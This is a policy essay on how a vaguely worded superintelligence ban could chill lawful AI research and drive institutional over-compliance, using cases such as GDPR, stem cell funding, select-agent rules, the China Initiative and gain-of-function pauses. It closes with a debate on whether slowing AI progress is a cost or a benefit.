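The studies offer some evidence about who would pull back if a ban were enacted. After GDPR, young companies lost more funding than older ones, and distant investors pulled back more than nearby ones. An American fund might therefore be slower than a British one to back a London AI start-up under Sobel's bill, even if lawyers told both that the start-up was probably legally safe. The timing of the fall in venture deals suggests people may react more strongly when enforcement begins than when legislators pass the law, so a ban could do damage later even if it looked harmless in its first months.

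The size of GDPR's effect can't be applied to a superintelligence ban. GDPR covered almost any company that handled Europeans' personal data, so most of the affected start-ups had to comply with it, and the cost of complying probably explains much of the 26.1% fall in deals. If legislators kept a superintelligence ban narrow, it would place no duties on most AI companies, and the 26.1% figure would greatly overstate the harm. If they kept broad rules on precursors and attached prison sentences to them, the ban could harm some kinds of work much more than GDPR did.

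A company unsure about GDPR could usually reduce its legal risk and keep its product, for example by asking for consent or deleting data it didn't need. A security firm whose model might have a forbidden ability has fewer options, because its customers may be paying for that ability. The firm could remove the ability or abandon the model, but extra paperwork would not make the model legal.

Companies also learned about GDPR by watching regulators enforce it. Janßen and colleagues report that European authorities had issued 1,054 fines, totaling more than €1.6 billion, by April 2022, so lawyers had many cases to study. Prosecutions for building superintelligence would probably be rare, especially if the ban worked. Developers might therefore wait many years for a court to explain what "greatly accelerate" means, and the defendant in the first case to settle it could go to prison.

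The FDA's experience suggests that officials could shorten that wait by publishing guidance. But the agency developed its guidance in a system where companies openly submitted devices to its reviewers for permission to sell them. Under a criminal ban, a developer with a borderline project might prefer not to tell the authorities about it, so officials would know less about the cases where guidance was most needed.

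## How have unclear or contested restrictions affected scientific research?

In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, and American work in that field fell behind for several years. Congress also tightened security around anthrax, Ebola and other dangerous germs, and research on them grew but became more expensive. Under the China Initiative, which began in 2018, the Justice Department prosecuted academics over their links with China. Many scientists who had broken no rule were frightened and stopped applying for federal grants, which makes this the closest of the three cases to a pure chilling effect.

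### Stem cells after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's 200 or more types of cell. A University of Wisconsin laboratory first isolated them from humans in 1998. The method destroyed an embryo, which made the research highly controversial politically. In August 2000 the Clinton administration invited scientists to apply for federal grants, but the new Bush administration put the applications on hold. A year later Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines, which are colonies of cells that keep renewing themselves, but not on new ones. The policy did not restrict research that private donors or state governments paid for.

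To measure the effect of Bush's policy, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how many papers cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells each year until 2007. They compared the citing papers by American authors with those from other countries. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was also discovered in 1998 but that the policy did not restrict. This second comparison accounts for the general spread of science to other countries, which would have reduced the American share of both fields.

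American stem cell research output was about 51% lower in 2001 than these comparisons would predict. The shortfall grew to 59% in 2002 and 2003, then shrank to an average of 29% between 2004 and 2007. By 2007 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Rich universities led the recovery. Output fell by about 33% on average at the 25 leading American universities and by 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities had almost fully recovered by the end of the period, but the others had not. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep this work physically separate from federally funded research, and a poorer university might have struggled to do the same. The output of Americans who worked with foreign co-authors also held up better, falling significantly only in 2001.

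The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the argument that Bush's limit increased stem cell funding by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to step in. Private money became important, and Furman and colleagues think it roughly matched public money in the years after the policy. But the new funding took time to arrive. New Jersey was the first state to pay out project grants, and it did so only in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

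The timing of the fall suggests that uncertainty caused part of it. Bush announced his policy in August 2001, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project took six months to a year to produce a paper, so the policy itself can hardly explain a 51% shortfall that same year. Doubt about what the next president would allow, which began during the close election of 2000, fits the timing better. The researchers accept that this uncertainty may have discouraged scientists, although they cannot separate its effect from that of the policy.

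Weak evidence suggests that the policy also harmed research it did not restrict. When Furman and colleagues used adult and animal stem cells as the comparison instead of RNA interference, American work on human embryonic stem cells was clearly behind only in 2002 and 2003. If scientists had moved from the restricted cells to the unrestricted ones, this comparison should have shown a bigger gap than the one with RNA interference, because the unrestricted field would have gained the work that the restricted field lost. American work on the unrestricted cells may therefore have suffered too, perhaps because many laboratories used both kinds. However, the researchers consider this a poor comparison because the two fields were closely connected.

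### Anthrax and Ebola

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act that year and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act in 2002. These laws created criminal penalties for mishandling "select agents", the some 60 germs and toxins on an official list, and required background checks and detailed record-keeping. A scientist could check whether her germ was on the list, but an AI researcher could not look up whether a system had a precursor trait such as the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research. The effects of the select-agent laws therefore come mainly from the burden of the rules and much less from doubt about their scope.

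*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Its control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the laws did not restrict. The study found that both restricted fields grew, with more papers published a year, new authors arriving faster, and more organisations working together. The work did not become concentrated in a few large institutions, although the researchers had expected it to.

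But government funding had also risen steeply, and scientists produced far fewer papers per dollar. *NEWS SCAN* (2010), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the figures in the first two columns below. The last column is calculated from them.

| Germ | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002, compared with before |
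|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, which the select agent rules cannot explain. If the same cause raised costs equally in the other two fields, the extra increase was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Reports of the study conflict on whether *Klebsiella* costs rose, however, and Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* describes the control as unchanged. Even the smaller figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. Dias and colleagues could not match particular grants to particular papers, and a sudden increase in funding can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar, because a new laboratory costs a great deal before it produces any papers.

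Interviews support the view that the rules caused part of the increase. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that some scientists needed twice as long to do their work because of the paperwork (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*). They had to record exact volumes even when moving germs between containers in the same laboratory. Research money went to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, got clearance for her high-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, but by 2010 new staff waited six to nine months before they could start training in one.

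Casman also said that the laws had inhibited work with foreign scientists. Her team's published results were more mixed. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research. It shrank in anthrax research, but only in work that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. This is surprising because those scientists were not handling the most dangerous material. Some may have avoided foreign partners out of caution, which would be a chilling effect, but the study counted papers and did not establish motives. It also found that scientists left select agent research at a higher rate than before, with no similar change in the *Klebsiella* field.

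Some fear of prosecution was reasonable. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes an early PATRIOT Act case against a graduate student who had kept anthrax samples in a university freezer. He faced prison and heavy fines, and ended up with a record that threatened his hopes of a military career.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to fight espionage and trade secret theft, and ended it in February 2022. Prosecutors accused a number of academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on official forms, rather than of spying. Some of these cases failed. In January 2022, for example, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. Scientists had long had to disclose outside support, but many had treated mistakes on the forms as a matter for their university rather than the FBI.

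*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed a survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent working in the United States and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers. According to SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, 61% had thought about leaving the country and 45% avoided applying for federal grants. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2023), covering the last months of the China Initiative and the weeks after it ended.

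Of the 445 survey respondents who avoided applying for grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% feared coming under suspicion because of their Chinese collaborators. These respondents are about a third of the whole sample, so the 45% figure presumably leaves out people who would not have applied anyway. Clearer forms and a chance to correct honest mistakes could have eased the first fear, but they would have done little about the second, which came from the investigators' choice of targets. Better drafting of a superintelligence ban would likewise do little to reassure researchers who distrusted the people enforcing it.

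Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists' moves, using the institutions that authors listed on more than 200 million papers. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), and two-thirds of those who left went to China.

That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the China Initiative, because departures had already been rising, and the pandemic, visa restrictions and better jobs in China could all have added to them. The survey included only people of Chinese descent, so it offers no comparison with other scientists. Xie and Lin also chair the data and research committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, the advocacy group behind the survey, according to the Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023).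 Frightened people may also have been more willing to reply. A separate survey at the University of Michigan had a similar result, with 64% of respondents feeling unsafe as researchers of Chinese origin, according to *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education*. That makes it less likely that the fear was limited to the people the Forum reached, but it doesn't show how many scientists changed their work.

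### Which effects would a ban have?

Bush's policy removed one source of money, and many scientists found another. Replacing lost money would be much harder for a project covered by the US bill's precursor ban, because anyone who funded it would also be breaking the law. Foreign partners would be less help too, since a British scientist who did her share of a joint project in London could still be prosecuted under the UK bill. The recovery in stem cell research is therefore weak evidence of how covered AI research would fare.

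The stem cell case is a better guide to what might happen to lawful AI projects that make funders nervous. Private funding for these projects would remain legal, so a university with rich donors could replace a grant that a cautious public funder had refused. A university without such donors might give up, as many less wealthy institutions seem to have done with stem cell research.

Both bills would also impose compliance costs, such as screening training data in the UK or submitting plans for advanced systems in the US. The experience with anthrax research suggests that a field can grow under expensive rules if a government is willing to cover the expense, as Congress did because it wanted vaccines and better detection. A government that wanted safer AI could likewise fund interpretability research, though each result would probably cost more than it does now. Research that a government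 did not consider urgent would have the extra costs without extra funding.

Fear of prosecution would be the most serious of the three effects for anyone whose work is close to what the precursor rules cover. During the China Initiative, a scientist could reduce her legal risk without changing her research by giving up federal grants. An AI researcher would have to change the research itself, because the bills punish the development of certain abilities regardless of who funds it. The possible sentences are also far heavier than a scientist would normally expect for a mistake on a grant form.

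But the share of AI researchers who reacted to a ban might be smaller than 45%. Many scientists of Chinese descent believed that investigators had singled them out for their origins, and had watched colleagues go through arrests and failed prosecutions. A protein researcher would have no comparable reason to expect to be investigated under a superintelligence ban, although one badly chosen prosecution could quickly change that.

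### Universities that rent their tools

Stem cell and anthrax laboratories could keep their own cells and bacteria, but university AI researchers often depend on models and computers that belong to companies. Like the hospital that rents a frontier model, these researchers could lose their tools if a supplier had to comply with a ban, even if their own work was lawful.

After a soldier died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Hensley spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus from a German institute. She told Grant that other countries had copied the strict American rules and that foreign laboratories had become hesitant to share their viruses. Her laboratory could therefore comply with every rule and still lack the viruses it needed for research. The UK draft would require suppliers of computing power to report suspicious customers, so a university that suddenly rented thousands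 of chips might also face delays while it explained why it needed them.

Researchers can reduce this dependence by downloading openly released models, which a company cannot easily take back. But the US bill forbids possessing a system with a precursor trait, so a university that kept its own copy might take on a legal risk that it would not have as a customer.

The role of companies in AI research also makes the harm from a ban harder to measure. Furman and colleagues could rely on counts of stem cell papers because academics publish most of what they find, but AI companies keep much of their best research secret. If they published less after a ban, they might be doing less research or just keeping more of it secret.

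For university research, economists could reuse the stem cell method. If Britain passed a ban and Germany did not, they could count how often scientists in each country built on well-known papers about predicting protein shapes, and compare that with a field of biology that makes little use of AI. A fall in Britain but not Germany, and only in protein research, would suggest a chilling effect. Academics afraid of the law might also move to large AI companies with lawyers to protect them, which would shift talent towards some of the companies the ban was meant to restrain. Economists would therefore need to check where the scientists who stopped publishing had gone.

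## Why do universities and companies restrict more than the law requires?

A researcher can correctly conclude that her project is legal and still never start it, because other people have to approve it. A compliance officer may lose her job if she approves a project that turns out to be illegal, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory will hear about it if she blocks a legal one. So even when everyone involved is sensible, an institution can restrict its own people or customers more than the law requires, which is called over-compliance.

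Suppose a compliance officer, rather than the researchers, decides whether to approve 100 borderline projects a year, each with a 1% chance of being illegal. If she approves them all, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks the law. If she rejects them all, she has no violations on her record, but she also stops about 99 lawful projects that the researchers would have approved.

Universities have a reason to approve projects, since they keep part of many grants to pay for buildings and administration, but the compliance office is unlikely to get credit for that income. If the office refuses a project, a famous professor can complain to the vice-chancellor, who may overrule the decision, while a doctoral student will probably pick another topic.

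### One project, four approvals

Suppose the interpretability group whose AI agents run experiments overnight works at a British university, and Parliament has passed Sobel's bill as ControlAI drafted it. The group must now have a person approve each "material stage" in advance, and no court has yet decided what that term means.

The university's legal office can't look up the answer, so it gives the safest advice, which is that a person must approve every experiment. The group agrees, so its agents now sit idle from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m.

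The funder's lawyers worry that section 22, the rule on people "partly responsible" for an offence, could cover a grants manager. ControlAI's draft lists "governance, approval or funding decisions" among the signs that a person influenced work in the UK. That list only helps a court decide whether an offence took place in the UK, but it would not reassure a nervous manager. If she has ten good applications for every grant, she can fund a different project and lose almost nothing.

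The university's insurer has no past claims to base a price on. English courts generally don't let insurance pay a criminal fine, so the policy would mostly cover legal costs. Those could still be high, because a trial over a new offence could be long and expensive. Insurers often exclude risks they can't price. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A university without cover might forbid the project even after its lawyers had approved it.

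The company that rents chips to the group can see the group's long overnight jobs but not their purpose. The group's fees are a tiny part of the company's income, so the company can refuse the work without losing much money.

If each of these four approved 80% of such projects, and they decided independently, only 41% of the projects would go ahead. In practice they would influence one another. The lawyers' approval might reassure the insurer, or the insurer's worries might alarm the funder. If a project were blocked, the group would find it hard to challenge that in court, because the government would not have refused anything.

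### Export controls and exempt research

American export controls exempt most university research, but the limits of the exemption are unclear. The controls apply to sending sensitive technology abroad and to "deemed exports", such as explaining it to a foreign student in an American laboratory. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which set a policy of keeping fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and the export regulations exempt it. A university can lose the exemption by letting a sponsor veto publication. The exemption also may not cover equipment or confidential data that a company supplies for the project.

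Research sponsors have tried to restrict work that the law exempts. A task force of two American university associations, the AAU and COGR, reported in 2004 that 20 universities had encountered 138 contract clauses limiting publication or the participation of foreign researchers. Some came from federal agencies, although government policy was not to restrict such research. Universities negotiated over many of the clauses, so the count indicates the pressure they faced but doesn't measure how much research they lost.

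Universities have also gone further than the law requires. In February 2015, the University of Massachusetts Amherst announced that it would stop admitting Iranians to several graduate programmes in science and engineering. It cited a 2012 sanctions law that required the State Department to refuse visas to Iranians preparing for careers in Iran's nuclear or energy industries. The law didn't require universities to reject anyone. The university dropped the policy later that month, after protests and a consultation with the State Department.

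University officials had some reason to be nervous. In 2009 a judge sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison for export offences. He had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from a US Air Force drone project. The university's export control officer had warned him, and prosecutors did not charge the university. A compliance officer could reasonably conclude from the case that a written warning protects the institution.

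Fines for universities have been much smaller. Princeton paid $54,000 in 2021 to settle a case about shipping animal pathogens abroad without licences. Universities may worry more about losing federal funding, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars a year for a large research university.

### Dangerous pathogens, 2014 to 2025

Gain-of-function research alters a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to anticipate epidemics and design vaccines, but an accident could start an epidemic. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

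The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped 21 projects, including some that aimed to make MERS infect mice so that scientists could test treatments on them. Agencies could grant exceptions for urgent work, and NIH eventually let ten projects resume, as Sara Reardon reported in Nature when the pause ended in December 2017. The other 11 waited the full three years. Officials had stopped almost twice as many projects as they later thought necessary, even though the pause named only three kinds of virus.

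President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 was much broader. It covered any infectious agent or toxin, and defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes, such as making a germ resistant to a useful drug. The research also had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences". Universities had prepared procedures for an earlier policy due to take effect on 6 May. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that by 9 May only one agency, NIH, had explained how it would apply the order.

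On 18 June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would suspend projects that met the definition and would not consider exceptions. It gave grant holders until 30 June to search their own work for anything it had missed.

Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's leaders overruled them. In a public statement included in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate and said its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had demanded the full list. He wanted it to include every project that could potentially fall under the definition.

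NIH suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), an organisation that campaigns for research on the disease. Officials had flagged 12 of these under the outcome about drug resistance. Most of the suspended studies looked for the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics or evade the immune system, which it already does in nature. NIH's reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe before Memoli added them to the list. He flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

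Treatment Action Group wants these grants restored, so it is not a neutral judge of their safety. But NIH confirmed in a statement that its leaders chose the longer list. The American Society for Microbiology, whose members do this kind of work, also complained that the agencies' action was "far broader than intended."

A replacement policy was due in early September 2025, but the White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the new policy, said he could see no practical reason for the delay (Reason, 2025). Because opponents of gain-of-function research still had no permanent ban, they were as frustrated as the suspended scientists.

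### Which mistake does the 2026 policy punish?

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, finally released in late July 2026, forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also requires an independent panel to review "potential" cases, meaning research that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and do serious damage to society. Before applying for a grant, a scientist must state in writing whether her project falls into either category.

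A scientist who wrongly answers "no" may lose her funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The review panel may audit up to 25% of "no" answers each year, but the policy has no similar audit of unnecessary "yes" answers. If she wrongly answers "yes", she has to write a risk-benefit analysis and, if an agency wants to fund her, wait about 90 days for the panel. The extra work and delay may make her project less attractive to the agency, but they aren't penalties.

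Her university has even more reason to prefer a "yes". Officials may treat her violation as the university's own and cut off its funding too. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's payments. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for money.

The policy sensibly limits the word "potential". Research has the potential for a dangerous result only if relevant experts would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. However, the definition of the review category uses "could potentially result in" rather than the defined phrase, so a cautious compliance officer could decide that the limit doesn't apply.

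The policy also exempts purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. A laboratory that designs proteins with AI could continue until somebody planned to make a dangerous protein. But a university that receives federal money must check all its life sciences research against the definitions. The policy counts bioinformatics and work on proteins as life sciences, so the exempt laboratory would still have to go through the compliance office.

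In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) calls the policy "a single, clear standard". But even some scientists who support tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In September a RAND working paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), recommended that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous.

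Universities could not wait for such criteria. Clemson University's compliance office explained the ban to researchers in August, in *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, when agencies still had months to issue their guidance. One passage of the federal policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November, and another gives them 180, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects NIH flagged in 2025 on hold until NIH's requirements and the review panel are in place. If NIH took the full 180 days, some tuberculosis studies would have been on hold for 18 months before the panel could start to consider them.

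### Security researchers

Computer security researchers look for flaws that criminals could exploit. Two American laws make some of them nervous. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids unauthorised access to computers.

In 2000 a music industry group publicly challenged hackers to defeat its new methods of protecting recordings. A team led by Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, succeeded and planned to present its results at a conference in April 2001. The recording industry's lawyer sent Felten a letter warning that publication could expose the team to legal action, with copies to Princeton's general counsel and the conference's organiser. The researchers withdrew the paper and later sued. The industry denied it had ever meant to take them to court, and they presented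 the work that August.

In 2005 Felten and his student Alex Halderman found security problems in software that Sony BMG's music CDs installed on customers' computers. They spent several weeks consulting lawyers before publishing anything, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had represented Felten in the earlier case. The delay left the public exposed, because customers kept playing the discs.

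Surveys suggest that fear of legal action is common among researchers. In a 2016 survey for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. But the survey asked about reporting flaws, so it doesn't show how many researchers avoided looking for them. In a 2017 study of legal risk, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues noted that sceptics could still dismiss evidence of a chilling effect on research as anecdotal.

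Some of the work researchers were afraid to do was probably legal all along. In 2016 a group of academics sued the US government because they wanted to test recruitment websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms of use forbade. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking such terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two years later, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

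The security industry grew enormously under both laws, so vague criminal law did not stop the field as a whole. Many companies now pay outsiders to find flaws, which gives researchers explicit permission to look. The firm with the AI vulnerability finder could get the same permission from its clients, but their permission would not be a defence under either superintelligence bill.

### Banks, chips and suspicion

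Section 12(10) of the UK draft requires anyone who supplies, controls or makes available AI chips to make a report once they know or suspect that somebody is using the chips in connection with an offence. A university that runs its own computing cluster would therefore have to report its own researchers if it knew or suspected they were doing this.

A provider that has no reasonable excuse for failing to report faces a civil penalty. The draft contains no penalty for a groundless report made in good faith, and it gives customers no right to learn about a report or contest it.

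Banks have worked under similar rules for decades. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), the economist Előd Takáts modelled a bank that knows more about its customers than the government does but can't fully explain how suspicious each transaction looks. As the fine for missing a criminal rises, the bank reports weaker and weaker suspicions, and investigators struggle to pick out the serious cases. If the bank reports everything, they learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Takáts suggested smaller fines and a fee for each report, to give banks a reason to hold back the weak ones.

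Suppose a computing company has 10,000 customers, five of whom are breaking the ban. Each report costs the company £100, and the penalty for failing to report an offender is £50,000, so it reports anyone it thinks is more than 0.2% likely to be guilty. If 1,000 customers meet that test, including all five offenders, 995 of the reports concern innocent people. Officials who have time to investigate only 50 of the reports, chosen at random, would find 0.25 offenders on average. If the company instead reported only its 50 strongest suspicions, and these included three of the offenders, officials would find all three.

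The UK draft would reduce this problem by requiring penalties to be proportionate to the failure and requiring the Home Secretary to publish guidance on what should make a provider suspicious. But suspicion is a low threshold in English law. In a 2006 money laundering case, the Court of Appeal held that it requires only a "more than fanciful" possibility. If courts read the new law in the same way, an interpretability group running unexplained jobs overnight might easily meet that threshold.

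The company can also avoid the question by dropping the customer. In 2013, a few months after HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money laundering failures, Barclays told about 250 money transfer firms that it would close their accounts. They included Dahabshiil, which many Somali families in Britain used to support relatives. Barclays could decide that Dahabshiil's account wasn't worth the risk without showing that the firm had broken the law. A computing company could make the same decision about a small university group.

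### Too little caution, and caution on purpose

Institutions also do less than the law requires. The US Government Accountability Office examined export controls at nine universities for a 2020 report and found gaps in risk assessment, staff training and internal audits.

An institution's caution may depend less on how clearly a rule is written than on which mistakes its superiors would notice. During the 2014 funding pause, NIH managers referred a proposal to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses and test whether the results could infect human cells, in work involving a Wuhan laboratory. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that an NIH committee let the work go ahead despite concerns. The group campaigns against such research, and scientists still dispute whether the experiments met the definition. But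 if its account is right, the same agency was too lenient in 2016 and too strict in 2025. In 2025 its leaders had a presidential order to obey, and overlooking a project would have embarrassed them more than suspending one unnecessarily.

Some supporters of strict rules want institutions to be cautious about borderline work. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson praised the 2026 policy for covering "grey zones", because no list can include every experiment that scientists might think of (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). He has a strong case for making a scientist stop and ask, since a leaked virus could kill millions, but his case is much weaker when expert reviewers have already judged a study safe. Delay may also lead to deaths, since tuberculosis killed about 1.3 million people in the year before NIH suspended the studies.

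The sponsors of a superintelligence ban could likewise defend a rule that made the interpretability group hesitate before automating its research, but they would find it harder to defend an insurer that refused to cover a hospital for using AI to write letters.

Clear guidance can reverse over-compliance quickly. In May 2019 the US government restricted exports to the Chinese technology company Huawei. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes many leading computing journals, responded by barring Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the export rules allowed them to take part. The Commerce Department already had officials who understood those rules. Under the US superintelligence bill, the pause on advanced AI would begin before the new Department of Artificial Intelligence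 had enough staff to answer such a question.

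## Would slower AI progress in general be a cost or a benefit?

Some people who fear superintelligence would be pleased if a vague ban slowed AI work in general. They argue that if ordinary progress leads towards superintelligence, every abandoned project gives people a little more time to make AI safe. Whether the delay would be worth the lost progress depends on how people would use the extra time, and on whether fear of breaking the ban would slow dangerous work or mostly other work.

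### The case for slowing AI down

Katja Grace, who studies the likely course of AI development, made an influential early argument for slowing down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The kinds of slowdown she discussed included "reducing the speed at which AI progress is made in general", which she thought might happen if funding for AI declined. A vague ban that frightened investors would have that effect. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI down, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

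She spends much of her essay arguing against the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Her examples of technologies that were held back include nuclear energy, human cloning and strep A vaccines. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that governments can delay a technology for decades, but it may also have led to many deaths.

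Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would go much further. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), their ban would also cover the computers that support advanced AI and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky had already considered the protein laboratory's situation in a 2023 article for Time. He wrote that he might make an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, but if that complicated matters at all he would drop it and "just shut it all down".

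PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, asks for less than a general slowdown. It wants an international pause in training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Work on a small medical model could continue during such a pause, so PauseAI's supporters need not see it as a benefit if a vague ban deterred protein researchers.

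### Pacing the frontier

Some AI companies also want more time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He pointed out that four years earlier AI models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now wrote most of the code at major AI companies. In September 2026 he called on the industry to pace its most advanced work, hoping to gain an extra year or two. The heads of OpenAI and xAI made similar calls.

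Amodei wants companies to reach the same goal more slowly, with the delay aimed at the most powerful models. That is very different from wanting a hospital to cancel its letter-writing software on its lawyers' advice.

Miotti wants to ban only superintelligence. He thinks slowing AI progress would not solve the problem, because superintelligence would be just as deadly if it arrived later. He calls AI in general "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness".

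Miotti is right if nobody uses the delay to reduce the danger, since a 50% chance of catastrophe in 2032 is little better than the same chance in 2030. But he also wants the United States and its allies to negotiate agreements with other countries and check how those countries use their chips. That takes time, so his own plan might benefit from slower progress.

### What a delay would cost

More than 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI eventually prevented one death in ten, reaching that point a year later would mean about six million more deaths. Nobody knows what proportion AI would actually prevent. A chilling effect that stopped only a few laboratories would lead to far fewer additional deaths, because others might make the same discoveries.

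Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, doubts that AI systems short of general intelligence would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials. But a delay could still do harm. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients, starting work on it a year later will probably mean that patients get it a year later.

ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that the benefits of AI are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks are speculative. It wants safety research to continue alongside the development of more capable AI. Sam Raus, writing for the conservative site Townhall, says businesses need the latest tools to defend themselves against AI hackers. His claim that a broad ban would stop AI models improving altogether exaggerates the reach of the US bill.

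ITIF also argues that China would keep developing AI, leaving America behind and the danger unchanged. Grace tests this kind of claim with a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to build powerful AI. A country gives up 1 unit to build. If it builds alone, it takes 10 units from the other, but building may also destroy everything, in which case each side loses 10. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each country does best to do what its rival does.

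The same payoffs imply that a country should always build if the chance is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%. Grace says she made up the numbers, and ITIF may still be right about China. But ITIF's prediction depends on how dangerous Chinese leaders think superintelligence is, as well as how much they want to win.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's.

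On those figures, launching superintelligence immediately gives people more expected years than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 60 years, that threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances. The best time to wait, in years, is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

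The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In it, p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk. The present death rate, m₀, is 1 in 40 a year, and the rate after a successful launch, m₁, is 1 in 1,400. If the figure in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting brings no net benefit.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
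|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

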